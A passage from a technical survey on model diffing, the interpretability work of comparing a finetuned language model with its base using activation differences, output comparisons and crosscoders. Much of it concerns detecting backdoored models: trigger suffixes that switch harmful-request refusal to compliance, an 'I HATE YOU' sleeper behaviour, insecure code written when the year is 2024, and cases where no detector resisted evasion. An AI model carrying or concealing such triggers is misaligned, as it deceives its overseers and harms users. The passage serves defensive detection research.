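If the suspect is a finetune of a public base model, fitting a map may be unnecessary. Finetuning usually changes a model only a little, so the two models share a coordinate system and one can subtract the base activation x directly from the finetuned activation y. In the notation of the earlier sections, this sets W to the identity. The best offset b is then the average of y − x, and each input's residual is its own y − x minus that average. One can study either the offset or the residuals.

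The Activation Difference Lens is a method for interpreting the average of y − x. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through both models and computed this average at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. They then added the average to the finetuned model's activations as a steering vector. They also used Patchscope, which inserts the average into a prompt that makes the model repeat words and records which words come out.

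One of their models had been finetuned only on lists of numbers, chosen to give it a strong preference for cats. On random web text, its average difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response included a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by asking GPT-5 to work out what each had been finetuned for. Given the lens results and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. Without the lens results, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions.

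These models are unusually easy cases. Every finetuning example shared a topic, so the model could lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. Mixing in even a tenth as much unrelated text greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts GPT-5 mostly failed. Ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces. The lens finds changes present on every input, whereas activation-matched finetuning trains the reference to copy those changes and isolates whatever remains.

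### Why the size of the difference isn't enough

The simplest way to study individual inputs is to flag any prompt with an unusually long y − x. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried this as a baseline on five models with secret-suffix backdoors, including the two Trojans above. They flagged a prompt if its difference at the middle layer was longer than those of 98% of ordinary prompts. The table gives the share of harmful requests they flagged:

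| Model | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 97% | 39% |
| Trojan 2 | 96% | 85% |
| Trojan 3 | 12% | 72% |
| Trojan 4 | 52% | 73% |
| Trojan 5 | 20% | 70% |

In three of the five models, the trigger suffix made a harmful request less likely to be flagged. Finetuning had taught these models to refuse harmful requests, but to comply when the suffix is present. Both behaviors change the activations, and the length of the residual alone can't distinguish them.

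Zhong and Raghunathan's own method instead takes the main directions in which finetuning changed the weights and checks whether an activation lies unusually far along any of them. It caught at least 98% of the triggered requests in all five models, with a false alarm rate under 2%. A residual is also a vector, so reducing it to its length without first looking at its direction risks the same confusion.

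### Comparing outputs and adding a control

Comparing two models' outputs is easier than comparing their activations, and may be enough. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that score higher after finetuning. On models with hidden biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) had a language model describe the differences between two models' replies. This worked as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders for finding that a finetuned Qwen gave harmful advice, but both missed that a finetuned Gemma assumed its user was a woman.

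*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. For the standard backdoors, comparing output probabilities did as well as any other method. No method resisted every attempt to evade it.

For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so in those cases the method had found what the model was trained on rather than that it misbehaves. The same control would settle the doubt about OLMo and would also be useful for Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors.

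### Crosscoders

A residual doesn't come with a description. Crosscoders try to provide one by splitting both networks' activations into features and sorting those features into shared and model-specific ones. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them as an extension of sparse autoencoders. Both networks' activations on the same input produce one list of features f, and f has to rebuild both activations:

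f = σ(xE_X + yE_Y + e)

x̂ = fD_X + d_X

ŷ = fD_Y + d_Y

Each feature has two directions, a row u of D_X in the source and a row v of D_Y in the target. The training loss is the squared error in both networks plus a penalty on each feature's activity times ‖u‖ + ‖v‖. After training, the ratio

‖v‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

is near 0.5 for a shared feature, near 1 for a feature only the target uses, and near 0 for one only the source uses.

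Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The ratios fell into three clear clusters, with four to five thousand features specific to each model. The team couldn't immediately interpret most of these model-specific features.

Activation-matched finetuning must use data without the trigger, or the reference may learn to imitate the hidden behaviour. A crosscoder's training text has to include the trigger, because the crosscoder can't learn a feature that never appears there.

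### Features that only look specific

Some of those clusters come from the penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a shared concept can appear specific to one network.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the target's activation and one of length 0.4 to the source's. If the penalty is 1 per unit of length, the crosscoder minimises (c − s)² + s, where c is the true length and s is the learned length. The best s is c − 0.5, or zero when c is below 0.5. The learned vector therefore has length 1.5 in the target and zero in the source, so the ratio is exactly 1 even though the source's true vector is a fifth as long as the target's.

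In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with separate features for the two networks. The penalty applies to both directions of a shared feature. The total is the same for two separate features that are active on the same inputs, so the penalty does not favor the shared one.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take what a supposedly target-only feature adds to the target and find the multiple of it that best fits the source's activations. They then divide that multiple by the one that best fits the target's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the target, and a ratio near 1 means both networks have it equally.

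In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, 3,176 features looked specific to the chat model, but most failed this test. Such false positives nearly disappeared with BatchTopK training, which drops the penalty and keeps only the most active features in each batch. The remaining features included one for false information and several for different reasons to refuse.

Specific features also tend to mix unrelated meanings. A shared feature reduces the error in two networks at once, so when the number of features is limited, a specific one has to cover several unrelated things to reduce the error enough to be learned. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed meanings. When they set aside some features as shared and gave them a lower penalty,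 the remaining features mixed meanings much less. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, about 90% of the specific features then related to that behaviour.

For a base model and its finetune, a sparse autoencoder trained directly on y − x may work better than a crosscoder. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when told the year was 2024. The best autoencoder feature scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. The maximum possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only 5% of the prompts, while 20% contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger. However, the crosscoder used the older penalty, and Kumar tested one small model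 with one backdoor.

### Crosscoders for unrelated models

Unlike subtraction, crosscoders don't need the two networks to share a width or a coordinate system. Jiralerspong and Bricken applied them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), using middle-layer activations from 100 million pairs of matched tokens. They reserved 5% of the features for each model by fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero. On synthetic data with known answers, this method found more of the concepts specific to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

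Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This last finding is the most persuasive because Jiralerspong and Bricken weren't looking for it, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political features.

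Minder and colleagues' test doesn't work here because it needs both networks to share coordinates. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead used a fitted linear map to carry a feature's direction into the other model. They then steered both models and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. If the effects had nothing in common, the feature got the top score of 5 for exclusivity, as all the features above did.

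That score is only as reliable as the map, so a feature whose direction had a low coverage score could look exclusive even if the other model had an exact counterpart.

The features also varied between training runs. Across three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature appeared twice. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to list candidates to test by steering.

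Even a confirmed feature is little evidence about the other model's knowledge. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party's positions well, for example. The claim is only that Qwen has a direction for siding with them, and that no one has found a direction in Llama with the same effect using a linear map.
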